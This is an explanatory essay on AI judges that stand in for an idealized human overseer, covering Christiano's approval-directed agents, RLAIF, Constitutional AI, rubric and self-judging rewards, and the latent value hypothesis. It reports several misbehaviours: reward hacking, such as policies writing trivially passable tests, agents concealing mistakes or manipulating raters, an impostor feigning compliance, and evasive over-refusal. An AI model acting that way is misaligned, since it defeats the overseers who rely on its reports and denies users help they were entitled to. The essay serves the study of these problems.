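# AI-generated feedback as a stand-in for the idealized approving overseer

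## What is the approving overseer that an AI judge is meant to replace?

AI-generated feedback is used to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. One model grades another's answers, and training makes answers that earn good grades more likely, so the grader strongly influences how the trained model behaves. People originally did this grading, but models now do much of it because they are faster and far cheaper.

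The theory of who should grade an AI came before the practice, and its central figure is the *idealized overseer*, the person whose approval should guide the AI, imagined as judging after long thought and with good help. A person's *considered judgment* is what they would conclude with enough time, information and assistance, as opposed to a quick rating. An *AI judge* is a language model that compares or scores another model's outputs, usually within seconds. To tell whether an AI judge can stand in for the idealized overseer, we need to know what the overseer was meant to do in the original proposal.

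### Hugh and Arthur

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people want), made that proposal in December 2014, in an essay that the reference site Arbital also carries, *Approval directed agents*. Most writing on AI safety at the time assumed machines that pursue goals, and looked for ways to give them agreeable ones. Christiano suggested a machine that works from approval instead. His example has a human, Hugh, and an AI agent, Arthur. Whenever Arthur has to act, it estimates the rating Hugh would give each possible action "if he considered it at length", and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Written as a formula, the rule is

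$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in A} \; \mathbb{E}\big[R_H(s,a)\big]$$

Here $s$ is Arthur's situation, $A$ is the set of actions open to it, and $a$ is any one of those actions. $R_H(s,a)$ is the rating, from 0 to 1, that Hugh would give action $a$ in situation $s$ after considering it at length. Arthur does not know this rating, so $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over all the ratings Arthur thinks possible, each weighted by its probability. $\arg\max$ selects the action with the highest average, and $a^*$ is the action Arthur takes. An agent that follows this rule is an *approval-directed agent*.

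Nearly everything of interest is in $R_H$. Arthur predicts what Hugh would say, without Hugh rating anything. Since nobody has to carry out the deliberation, Christiano could give the imagined Hugh many assistants, powerful computers, the benefit of hindsight, and more time than any real decision would justify. Hugh can even think in depth about each small step by which Arthur reaches a decision. Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to Arthur and would look good to Hugh, so its decisions are limited by the less capable of the two. When playing chess, for example, Arthur chooses moves Hugh would think good, which may not be the best moves. Giving Hugh more resources raises the limit he places on Arthur's decisions. Christiano expected people to raise it further by having each agent help oversee its successor, an idea that later grew into imagined trees of assisted overseers.

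The way Hugh rates also matters, because a good overseer has to convey how much is at stake in a choice as well as which option is better. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to every other, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. Christiano offered two remedies. Hugh can rate actions by what was sensible given what Arthur knew, or he can make the ratings reflect the stakes. For example, he could give 1 to a safe crossing, 0 to a collapse, 0.995 to a needless wait and 1 to a wait that avoids a collapse. Crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, but waiting now has one slightly above 0.995, so Arthur waits.

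Christiano preferred approval to goals mainly because they fail differently. A machine with a slightly mistaken goal has a motive to hide the mistake, because people who found it would change the goal. An agent with a slightly mistaken picture of Hugh's approval has no such motive, so Christiano expected the design to "fail gracefully". In his example, Hugh is so apathetic that he rates actions only superficially, and Arthur works listlessly until somebody notices and Hugh corrects the fault. Even a weak model of Hugh should predict that he disapproves of actions that take control away from him and approves when Arthur consults him, so Hugh can still correct most errors.

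Christiano notes that this argument fails if Hugh approves of actions that conceal the mistake, or if Arthur ends up predicting the approval of somebody other than Hugh. In the second case, a rational impostor would approve of whatever looked reasonable to Hugh, for fear of losing its influence, and Arthur would look well behaved until the impostor no longer needed Hugh's trust. Christiano thought this unlikely because a failed attempt to specify Hugh would probably not specify a different intelligence of Hugh's level by accident. That reassurance is weaker for AI judges, because developers who use them now routinely and deliberately put a different, capable system in Hugh's place. It does not follow that the judge has aims of its own.

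Christiano worried that if the imagined Hugh reflected for a very long time, the reflection might change him. He might come to care less about the real world, or become convinced that he was living in a simulation, and his ratings would then express values that the Hugh who set up the system never held. The danger was especially severe in another of Christiano's schemes, an attempt at what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls indirect normativity, which means specifying what is good by describing how to find out what is good. For approval-directed agents, Christiano preferred "what I would say after a few hours", ideally hours spent at a desk under completely normal conditions. In that time, a person's values and beliefs should not drift far, strange lines of thought have less room to develop, and an agent can predict the result more easily. Some questions need more than a few hours, so Christiano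 proposed strengthening the overseer in small steps, each easier to foresee than one large leap.

### From Hugh's rating to a model's score

The essay considers several ways to tell a machine what "Hugh's approval" means. In the easy case, the machine can already answer questions in plain language, so one can ask it how good Hugh would think an action was if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. Christiano was less comfortable with a machine that must learn approval from labelled examples. In practice, machines have learned from such examples, and four terms describe this approach.

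The *policy* is the model being trained. For any prompt, it gives each possible response a probability, and training changes those probabilities. A *preference model*, or reward model, is a second network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single numerical score. Developers fit it to comparisons, which are pairs of responses with the better one marked, so that preferred responses get higher scores.

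In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people supply the comparisons. The policy then generates responses, the preference model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. *Reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF) works the same way, except that an AI judge supplies the comparisons or the scores themselves. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term and had the judge compare responses using a short list of written principles.

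A standard equation connects comparisons to scores. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, give it in this form:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ for the prompt $x$, and $r$ is the score. The function $\sigma$ turns a difference in scores into a probability, so equal scores give 50% and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. Liu and colleagues describe RLAIF as replacing the human probability on the left with an AI proxy. A gap in scores measures only how predictably raters prefer one response. Comparisons therefore lose the information Arthur needed on the bridge, which was how much depended on the choice.

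The people who supplied the first comparisons spent far less time on each one than Hugh would. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, one of the founding papers of RLHF, trained simulated robots and game-playing agents on the judgments of what they too called a "human overseer". The overseers were contractors who compared pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and took three to five seconds on average per comparison. A whole experiment used between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time, roughly what Christiano's 2014 essay had granted to a single rating. Haste probably did little harm when the question was which of two simulated robots moved better. Written answers are harder to judge, but the ratings are still quick. In the data for *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), a study that simulates individual raters, 21 evaluators per dataset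 judged 100 items each, with a median of 48 seconds of active time per judgment for harmlessness and 47 for helpfulness. Three hours of thought would be more than 200 times as long. Even when the evaluators also talked through their reasons afterwards, the average was only about six minutes.

So an AI judge usually replaces a contractor who has less than a minute for each judgment. The AI could judge better than that contractor and still fall well short of Hugh. If it copied the contractor perfectly, it would also reproduce all the habits that come from reading in a hurry.

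The human overseer was always going to need some replacement. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, doubts the methods Christiano later proposed for building such agents but thinks the approval idea is worth rescuing. He says a powerful approval-directed agent would probably need billions or trillions of evaluations, far more than anyone could hire people to make. A "learned substitute" must make them instead, and Byrnes thinks the hard part is what happens when its judgments diverge from the truth. Cost is another reason to replace people. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook that shares its title with the statisticians' survey, puts one piece of human preference data at about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, and one piece of AI feedback at under a cent.

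With an AI judge in place, the question "what would Hugh say on reflection?" gives way to "what does this model say, given this prompt?" The change is plain in the formula for training. Let $J_p(x,y)$ be the score that a judge with instructions $p$ gives to response $y$ for prompt $x$. In the simplest arrangement, where this score is itself the reward, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that achieves

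$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[J_p(x,y)\big]$$

where $\rho$ is the collection of prompts and the average runs over prompts and over the responses the policy writes to them. Hugh appears nowhere in this expression. In Arthur's rule the rating was a fact about a person. Arthur could be wrong about it, and further evidence about Hugh could put Arthur right. Here the judge's output is the reward, and a mistaken output counts exactly as much as a sound one. Whatever remains of Hugh is in the data that trained the judge and in the wording of $p$. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how policies exploit their rewards, describes the resulting target as a compression of another model's approximation of human values.

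A developer could put Christiano's own question into the prompt and have the model predict what a named person would think after a few hours. Language models come close to the question-answering machine of his easy case. But he assumed a machine whose answers were its honest estimates, while a judge outputs whatever its training has made likely, so even a well-worded question may get a bad answer. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI preference data has low noise and high bias. Noise tends to cancel over thousands of comparisons, but a consistent bias does not, and the policy learns it.

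### Four tests for a stand-in

Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant to review her plan for a business that delivers lunches to offices. She will charge $12 a lunch, spend $7 on ingredients and packaging, and expects to keep $5 as profit. She has left out the courier, who costs $6 a lunch, so she would lose a dollar on every sale. The assistant drafts two reviews. The kind one praises the menu and branding and advises her to watch delivery costs. The blunt one points out the loss and tells her not to sign a kitchen lease until she has found a cheaper way to deliver. An AI judge has to choose between the reviews, and the founder is the overseer whose approval it should supply.

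*Fidelity* is the test of whether the judge tracks the person's values. This founder may want above all to protect her savings and give her brother a job, with no interest in running a large company. A judge that favours whichever review promises the fastest expansion then fails the test, even if its arithmetic is good. Fidelity is always to a particular person, and an investor with money in thirty such ventures might want her to gamble on expansion.

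A judge can know what a person values and still judge as that person would in a hurry. The test of *reflection* is whether it judges as the person would after thought. A founder may well prefer a kind review of her plan in the first minute, but she would prefer a blunt one after an afternoon with a spreadsheet. A judge trained on one-minute ratings could reproduce her first reaction every time and still score well against quick human labels. Christiano's worry about long reflection is a reason to limit how much reflection the judge should imitate. After meditating on her plan for decades, the founder might conclude that business is pointless, which wouldn't help her with the decisions she has to make this week.

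The blunt review is worth more only if the judge can see that it is right. The test of *advantage* is therefore whether the judge understands at least as much as the agent it rates. A judge that overlooks the courier cannot tell a sound warning from groundless pessimism, and may mark the blunt review down for its tone. Arthur and Hugh face the same limit, which becomes more restrictive as the policy improves. Byrnes imagines an AI working on futuristic nanotechnology that considers a plan in terms no living supervisor has heard of. A learned imitation of that supervisor would have no basis for judging the plan. Bai and colleagues' hopes for AI supervision similarly depend on the supervisor's capability scaling with that of the model it supervises, and on the supervisor staying aligned with its developers' goals, which amounts to fidelity.

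Researchers can check a judge for fidelity, reflection and advantage on a fixed set of reviews. *Resistance to exploitation* needs a different experiment, which tests whether the judge's verdicts hold when the agent optimizes against them. Suppose the judge correctly picks the blunt review. Over thousands of rounds of training, the policy produces more of whatever the judge rewards, and the easiest way to score well may be to include a grave opening warning and a neat table of risks, whether or not anyone has priced the courier. *Reward hacking* means raising the reward by exploiting errors in it, without doing the intended task better. Liu and colleagues explain why a judge's past accuracy offers little protection. Optimization moves the policy toward responses that were rare or absent when developers measured that accuracy, so the measurement does not guarantee accuracy on the new responses.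 In the experiments of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a policy trained against a single AI judge received more and more reward while the accuracy of its final answers fell.

Christiano anticipated that Hugh might rate some actions highly because he misunderstands them, and that an agent that maximized Hugh's approval might find and take those actions. Christiano hoped to make Arthur's internal reasoning approval-directed too, so that Arthur would never look for Hugh's errors.

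More recently, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) addressed part of the problem in *MONA* by changing the reward. They reward an agent for each step as it takes it, and include in that reward an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be. Later results don't affect the reward for earlier steps, so the agent gains nothing by setting up a trick several steps ahead. They tried this on a model that had to write tests for a program and then write the program. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were trivial to pass. With MONA, it earned less measured reward but did much better on a separate set of high-quality tests. The overseer can be a person, an AI approver or even a prediction market. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that in every case the agent keeps an incentive to manipulate the source of the approval within a single step, for instance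 by making a rater believe that a bad action will turn out well. Google DeepMind's researchers likewise accept in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that a highly powerful agent could still exploit approval feedback.

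## How does an AI judge turn written principles into a training signal?

To train a model on written principles, they must first be converted into numbers. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, developed a way to do this called Constitutional AI. It was the first RLAIF system, and later methods are easiest to understand as changes to it.

### Constitutional AI, step by step

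Anthropic's earlier assistant refused many controversial questions and could keep giving stock refusals for the rest of a conversation, because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive responses to harmful requests. The instructions probably contributed, since they asked workers only to choose the more harmless response, and few responses are more harmless than "I can't answer that". Bai and colleagues wanted an assistant that would engage with harmful requests and explain its objections. They wrote a constitution of 16 principles about harm, which they say they chose in a fairly ad hoc way, and had a model do all the harmlessness labelling.

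The procedure starts with a model that RLHF has made helpful but not harmless. Researchers give it a prompt designed to elicit a harmful answer, and it often gives one. They then prompt it to criticize that answer in light of one randomly drawn principle, and then to rewrite the answer. They repeat both steps on each new answer, for four rounds in all, drawing a principle at random each time. The model sometimes wrote a critique when it was supposed to write a revision, so the researchers added worked examples of both to the prompt.

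The first revision almost always removed most of the harm. But many of the critiques were inaccurate or overstated, and large models' revisions were about as harmless without them. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent. But if a revision is just as good without its critique, the critique is poor evidence of why the model changed its answer.

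Next, the researchers fine-tuned a fresh model on the revised answers, training it to produce them directly. They mixed in ordinary helpful answers so that the model stayed useful. This model is the starting policy for reinforcement learning, which needs to change it less because it already writes fairly harmless answers.

Judging begins after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model writes two responses to each harmful prompt. A separate language model, usually one trained only to predict text, receives the prompt, the two responses labelled (A) and (B), and a multiple-choice question about which response is better according to one randomly drawn principle. The judge doesn't have to write an answer, because a language model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text. The researchers read off its probabilities for "(A)" and "(B)" and rescale them to add up to 1. If the judge gives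 0.56 to "(A)" and 0.14 to "(B)", the label is 80% for A and 20% for B.

Such a label is called a *soft label*, while a hard label would record only that A won. Soft labels worked much better. Bai and colleagues suspect this is because the judge's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that on their test questions, verdicts it gave an 80% probability were right about 80% of the time.

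The judge produced 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness, but the 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness still came from people, so the first RLAIF system was a hybrid. The researchers trained a single preference model on both sets. Its input doesn't include the principle behind each verdict, so one score has to cover all 16 principles. If the judge prefers A at 80% under one principle and at 40% under another, the best single prediction is 60%. Using many principles made the scores more robust, but it also means that the balance between them is set by random draws rather than by a decision about which matters more.

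Reinforcement learning then trains the policy against the preference model, as in RLHF. When the researchers ran this stage too long, the policy became overly harsh, or added boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its responses to hostile prompts. One such line ended an answer about whether terrorist attacks can be justified. Kind phrases presumably raised the score in many comparisons, so the policy learned to add them everywhere. Rewriting some principles to discourage accusatory answers seemed to help.

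### What an 80% verdict does to the policy

The order in which a judge reads two responses can affect its choice, so Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results. If the blunt review of the lunch business gets 90% when it comes before the kind one and 70% when it comes after, its label is 80%.

The preference model has to turn this label into scores. By the standard equation, the probability that A wins is $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$, where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two reviews. Training pushes that probability toward the label, and the two match when

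$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$$

A real preference model fits thousands of comparisons at once and will only come close to this gap.

Reinforcement learning then usually balances two aims, a high reward and a small departure from the starting policy $\pi_0$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from where they began, and $\beta$ is the price of moving. The policy that does best on this objective is

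$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each response keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. For two responses, $Z(x)$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)}\; e^{\,(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$$

Suppose the assistant starts out equally likely to write either review, and $\beta = 0.5$. The factor is $e^{1.39/0.5} = 4^2 = 16$, so the trained assistant writes the blunt review 16 times for every kind one, or about 94% of the time, compared with the judge's 80%. With $\beta = 1$ the odds would match the judge's 4 to 1, and with $\beta = 0.1$ they would be more than a million to one. If the judge is wrong about the founder, training magnifies the error by the same factor.

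This arithmetic helps explain why Constitutional AI limited the confidence of some of its labels. Bai and colleagues also tried a judge that reasoned in writing before it chose. The reasoning usually settled on one response, so the judge's probabilities were close to 0 or 1. A 99% label implies odds of 99 to 1, which $\beta = 0.5$ would turn into 9,801 to 1. The policy learned to give more extreme responses, so they clamped the labels, first to between 20% and 80% and then, with better results, to between 40% and 60%. At 60%, the same $\beta$ gives odds of only 2.25 to 1.

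The formula describes the end point of ideal training, which real training doesn't reach. Developers also vary the objective. Moonshot AI uses a loss built on nearly the same relation for its Kimi K2 model, according to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025). This loss measures change from the previous version of the policy, so each round of training can shift the odds again.

### Direct scores, written reasons and rubrics

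A preference model's scores become less reliable as training moves the policy away from the responses it wrote at the start. Lee and colleagues avoided this by dropping the preference model. In their direct method, the judge rates each response from 1 to 10 during training, and the reward comes from the average rating, weighted by the judge's probabilities:

$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i \mid x, y)$$

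If the judge assigns the blunt review a 70% chance of an 8 and a 30% chance of a 6, the review's score is 7.4. The researchers then rescale scores to between −1 and 1. Rewards on that scale can differ by at most 2, so at $\beta = 0.5$ the factor cannot exceed $e^4$, or about 55. A preference model's scores have no built-in limit. The direct method avoids collecting comparisons and training a second network, but the judge has to score every response the policy generates.

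With earlier models, developers commonly read off the probabilities the judge gave to two letters, but Lambert reports that they now more often use a judge that explains its reasoning and then picks an answer. Lee and colleagues combined the two methods by having the judge write a rationale, adding it to the prompt, and then reading off the probabilities. Developers can inspect the written reasons, but the faulty critiques in Constitutional AI are a reason not to assume that they caused the verdict.

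A *rubric* breaks one broad question into many narrow ones. Lambert gives an example for a museum curator who wants five obscure artifacts for an exhibition. Five criteria are hard rules, such as whether the response lists exactly five artifacts, and five are looser principles about qualities such as clarity and precision. Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, turn such a list into a reward as follows:

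$$S = \frac{\sum_i p_i \, m_i}{\sum_{i:\,p_i > 0} p_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the number of points for criterion $i$ (negative if the criterion describes a fault), and $m_i$ is 1 if the judge finds that the response meets the criterion and 0 otherwise. A final step keeps $S$ between 0 and 1.

A rubric for the founder's review might give 5 points for saying that she loses a dollar on each lunch, 3 for advising her to find cheaper delivery before she signs a lease, and 2 for an encouraging tone. The blunt review then scores 0.8 and the kind one 0.2. The judge's task is easy because whoever wrote the rubric had already noticed the courier's cost. If they had missed it, only the points for tone would remain, and the kind review would score 1 and the blunt one 0.

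It matters who writes the rubrics. Ye and colleagues trained on HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations, for which practising physicians annotated the criteria. But training needs a rubric for nearly every prompt, and models often write them. Lambert reproduces a prompt that gives a model a science question and a reference answer and asks for 7 to 20 weighted criteria. In *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026), a model reads reports of an agent's failed and successful runs and proposes criteria that would tell them apart. It also writes more specific replacements for criteria too broad to separate good runs from bad ones. These criteria can be no better than the standard used to sort the runs into successes and failures.

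A judge can also supply a correction instead of a score. Lambert describes how Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trained its Composer 2.5 model partly this way. A judge with a list of common bugs reads the model's attempts and inserts a hint wherever it finds a bug. Training then moves the model's probabilities toward those it produces when the hint is included. This resembles the critique-and-revision stage of Constitutional AI, but the model learns from the corrected probabilities at each step instead of copying a finished rewrite.

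### When the policy is its own judge

Kimi K2 learns mathematics and programming from rewards that a program can check. For creative writing and other open-ended tasks, Moonshot uses what it calls a self-critique rubric reward, in which K2 compares its own responses in pairs and ranks them. To make K2 a competent judge, Moonshot first trained it on preference data, which it describes only as a mixture of open-source and in-house datasets.

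K2 judges responses using several rubrics. Under the core rubrics, responses should be clear, naturally conversational and objective in tone, without flattery. Two fixed rules, meant to prevent reward hacking, forbid opening compliments and explanations of why the response is good. Moonshot's data team adds further rubrics for particular kinds of instruction. Some rubrics can be mandatory, but K2 may weigh the others against what the report calls its "internal priors", so its own learned preferences influence its judgments by design. During reinforcement learning, Moonshot keeps updating the judge on tasks with checkable answers and hopes this will also improve its judgment of essays and advice.

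The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* acknowledges that K2 may sound more certain than it should, because the rules penalize phrases such as "I might be wrong" and the rubrics reward a single clear answer. A reviewer who suspected that the founder had left out a cost, but couldn't tell how large it was, would score badly under such rules for saying so. The fault here is in the written standard, so even a judge that applied the standard perfectly would reproduce the fault.

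Ye and colleagues went further and used the current policy as the only judge during training. For each medical question, the model writes four answers and checks each one against every criterion, 11 on average, so one question takes about 44 judgments. The update depends on how far each answer's score lies above or below the average of the four, divided by their standard deviation. If the judge raises all four scores by the same amount, the average rises equally and the update stays the same. However, dividing by the standard deviation exaggerates small differences, so scores of 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.82 push the policy just as hard as scores of 0, 0, 0 and 1. Ye and colleagues also left out the penalty for moving away from the starting policy, so no $\beta$ limits how far training on the judge's preferences can move the policy.

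Ye and colleagues began with Qwen3-32B, Alibaba's open model, and tested it on HealthBench's 1,000 hardest questions. Its score rose from 0.147 to 0.500, compared with 0.446 when a fixed copy of the original model did the grading during training. The model's agreement with physicians' grading did not decline during training, but its answers became longer, less concise and less readable. Another AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, gave the final scores using the physicians' criteria. The choice of judge matters a good deal. When the untrained Qwen model graded its own answers, it gave them 0.288, almost twice the 0.147 that GPT-4.1 gave. Ye and colleagues attribute the gap to errors by weaker graders, which tend to raise scores.

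### Claude's constitution and what Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic's method has changed a lot since the 16 principles. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which is more than 35,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read) long, according to Willison (2026) in *Claude's new constitution*. A user had extracted the text from Claude Opus 4.5 shortly after its release in late 2025, and Anthropic confirmed that the text was part of the training.

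Anthropic's earlier constitution for Claude was a list of separate principles. The new one mostly explains what Anthropic wants and why, with a few absolute prohibitions for the most serious cases. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) argue in *Claude's Constitution* that rules without explanations can teach the wrong lesson. If Claude learned always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this didn't help the person, it might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the people it talks to. They concede that relying on judgment makes behaviour less predictable and harder to evaluate.

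That trade-off applies to a judge as well. With one short principle per question, a researcher could see which sentence a verdict was supposed to rest on. A long document that calls for a holistic weighing of considerations leaves more to the model that reads it. But the document comes closer to describing considered judgment than "choose the less harmful response" did. Claude is meant to attend to people's deeper goals and long-term flourishing as well as their immediate wishes, which would favour the blunt review. Judges may not follow such a text, however good it is.

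Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, the announcement that accompanied the text, confirms that Claude uses the document to produce training data, including conversations where the constitution might be relevant, responses that fit its values, and rankings of possible responses. Anthropic can use all of these to train later versions, so AI feedback based on a written standard is still part of how it trains Claude. The announcement says that Anthropic uses the constitution at "various stages" of training, but it does not specify how many rankings Claude produces, how much of the document Claude reads for each one, whether the rankings train a preference model, or what share of the feedback still comes from people.

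Moonshot discloses more about its judge, including the wording of its core rubrics and fixed rules. According to Lambert, NVIDIA's published recipes combine human preferences bought from the data company Scale AI with feedback from language models. He adds that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, which gives them a reason to keep their exact mixtures private.

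### Where human judgment enters

The most careful human thought in these pipelines goes into the written standard. Anthropic's staff took Claude's constitution through several rounds of revision, with comments from outside reviewers, and this is far more deliberation than any crowdworker gives to a comparison. Even there the human contribution is not pure, since Claude models commented on drafts and in many cases wrote the first version of a passage. People also write some rubrics, and in hybrid systems they label some of the responses. The application of the standard to a particular response is usually left to the model. Constitutional AI is the case with the fullest public record:

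| Step | What people did | What models did |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | Wrote all 16 | Nothing |
| Critique and revision | Wrote the instructions and worked examples | Wrote every critique and revision |
| Harmlessness comparisons | Labelled none | Labelled all 182,831 |
| Helpfulness comparisons | Labelled all 135,296 | Wrote the responses |
| Prompts for reinforcement learning | Wrote about 178,000 | Wrote about 1.1 million |
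| Rewards during reinforcement learning | Chose the training settings | Scored every response |
| Tests of the resulting models | Made about 18,400 comparisons | Wrote the responses |

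## Why should a model's own judgments carry human values?

Suppose an assistant writes the founder a kind review of her lunch business, but the same model prefers a blunt review when asked to compare the two. If the model could already recognize that the kind review was worse, we need to explain why it wrote it, and if it couldn't, its verdict is worth little. The model received no new information about the founder or her courier between writing the review and making the comparison. Processing data cannot add information about their source, a basic result of information theory called the data processing inequality.

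*Why Does RLAIF Work At All?* (Young, 2026) proposes the *latent value hypothesis*, which holds that learning to predict vast amounts of text in pretraining leaves human values encoded in a model's internal representations. On this account, the model makes little use of these values in its ordinary writing, but a constitution brings them out when the model judges. Training on the judgments then connects these values to what the model writes, without teaching it new ones. The constitution does add a little information, since it reflects the developers' choice of what should count.

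### Values as directions

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, which are points in a space with thousands of dimensions. Let $h(x,y)$ be the point for response $y$ to prompt $x$. Some directions in this space correspond to properties of the text, such as rudeness, and the inner product $\langle h, v\rangle$ measures how far a response lies along direction $v$.

Young assumes that the true value of a response, $S$, depends on a single direction $v^*$:

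$$S(x,y) = \langle h(x,y), v^*\rangle + \epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is random noise that covers whatever the representation misses. The generation direction $w$ describes what the untrained policy tends to write, so $\log \pi_0(y \mid x) = \langle h(x,y), w\rangle + g(x)$, where $g(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The constitution direction $v_c$ describes how the model judges with constitution $c$ in its prompt: the model prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(\langle h(x,y_1) - h(x,y_2), v_c\rangle)$, the standard equation for comparisons with score $r = \langle h, v_c\rangle$.

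If we put that score into the formula for the best policy and take logarithms, we get

$$\log \pi^*(y \mid x) = \langle h, w\rangle + \tfrac{1}{\beta}\langle h, v_c\rangle + g'(x) = \langle h,\, w + \lambda v_c\rangle + g'(x), \qquad \lambda = \tfrac{1}{\beta}$$

with $g'(x)$ again fixing the total. Training therefore moves the generation direction from $w$ to $w + \lambda v_c$, and it moves further when $\beta$, the price of departing from the starting policy, is low.

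To find out whether the move helps, Young calculates how the average response changes. Training makes responses more likely the further they lie along $v_c$, so the average of any feature that varies together with $\langle h, v_c\rangle$ shifts too. For small $\lambda$ the average of $h$ moves by $\lambda \Sigma_w v_c$, where $\Sigma_w$ is the covariance matrix of $h$ over the responses the starting policy writes. The average true value then changes by about

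$$\lambda \,\langle \Sigma_w v_c, v^*\rangle$$

Training improves the policy if this is positive. If responses vary equally in all directions, it is positive whenever the angle between $v_c$ and $v^*$ is less than 90°. The covariance matters because training depends on differences between responses. If no draft mentions the courier, no verdict can reinforce doing so.

Young's abstract sets a stricter condition than this theorem, that $v_c$ must match true values better than $w$ does. Improvement doesn't require this, but solving the puzzle does, because the condition explains why the judge has anything to teach the writer. Young attributes the difference between $v_c$ and $w$ to dilution. If only a small fraction $\eta$ of the training text concerns values, then $w$ aligns with $v^*$ only to a degree of about $\eta$. A constitution addresses values directly, so Young supposes that $v_c$ lies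 almost exactly along $v^*$, which leaves a gap of about $1 - \eta$. This is plausible, but it assumes most of what the argument needs to show, which is that the constitution picks out the right direction.

### An example in two dimensions

Young works through a case with only two dimensions and $\lambda = 1$. The true-value direction is $v^* = (1, 0)$. The generation direction, $w = (0.1, 0.995)$, is almost at right angles to it, so the untrained policy is nearly indifferent to value. A good constitution activates $v_c = (0.95, 0.31)$, and training gives

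$$w + v_c = (1.05,\ 1.305)$$

Scaled to length 1, this is about $(0.63, 0.78)$, so the component along $v^*$ has risen from 0.1 to 0.63. An adversarial constitution activates $(-0.8, 0.6)$ instead, which gives $(-0.7, 1.595)$, or about $(-0.40, 0.92)$ after scaling. The component along $v^*$ is now negative, so the policy favours worse responses.

To apply these directions to the founder's reviews, we can place the blunt review at $(1, 0)$ and the kind one at $(0, 1)$. The log odds are the difference between their inner products with the generation direction.

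| Policy | Generation direction | Odds of kind to blunt |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | (0.1, 0.995) | 2.4 to 1 |
| Good constitution, λ = 1 | (1.05, 1.305) | 1.3 to 1 |
| Good constitution, λ = 2 | (2.0, 1.615) | 0.7 to 1 |
| Adversarial constitution, λ = 1 | (−0.7, 1.595) | 9.9 to 1 |

Even with a good constitution, the assistant writes the kind review slightly more often at $\lambda = 1$. It has improved, but it doesn't yet get the founder's case right.

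Young proves that adversarial constitutions exist if pretraining encodes antisocial norms and some prompt can activate them. These conditions seem likely to hold for a model trained on internet text. An attacker would need access to the training pipeline, so Young worries more about accidents. For example, a constitution that praises authenticity or "not being preachy" might activate a harmful direction. Young therefore recommends testing constitutions by their effect on behaviour, and combining several so that one bad direction has less effect. *Reverse Constitutional AI* (2026), which applies RLAIF to producing toxic data, describes the malicious use of constitutional principles as largely unexplored.

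### The ceiling

A perfect constitution would set $v_c = v^*$, but the judge would still miss whatever is in $\epsilon$. Young measures how much the representation captures by $\rho$, the correlation between $\langle h, v^*\rangle$ and the true value $S$. Suppose a judge picks the better of two random responses, and true value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma_S$. A judge that saw $S$ itself would gain $\sigma_S/\sqrt{\pi}$ over an average response (here $\pi$ is the number), while the best constitutional judge gains only $\rho$ times as much. The shortfall is

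$$\frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma_S}{\sqrt{\pi}}$$

If $\sigma_S$ is 10 points and $\rho = 0.8$, perfect judgment gains 5.6 points and the best constitution gains 4.5. Collecting more comparisons from the same judge doesn't close that gap. Young proves the result for a choice between two responses and says that standard arguments extend it to whole policies.

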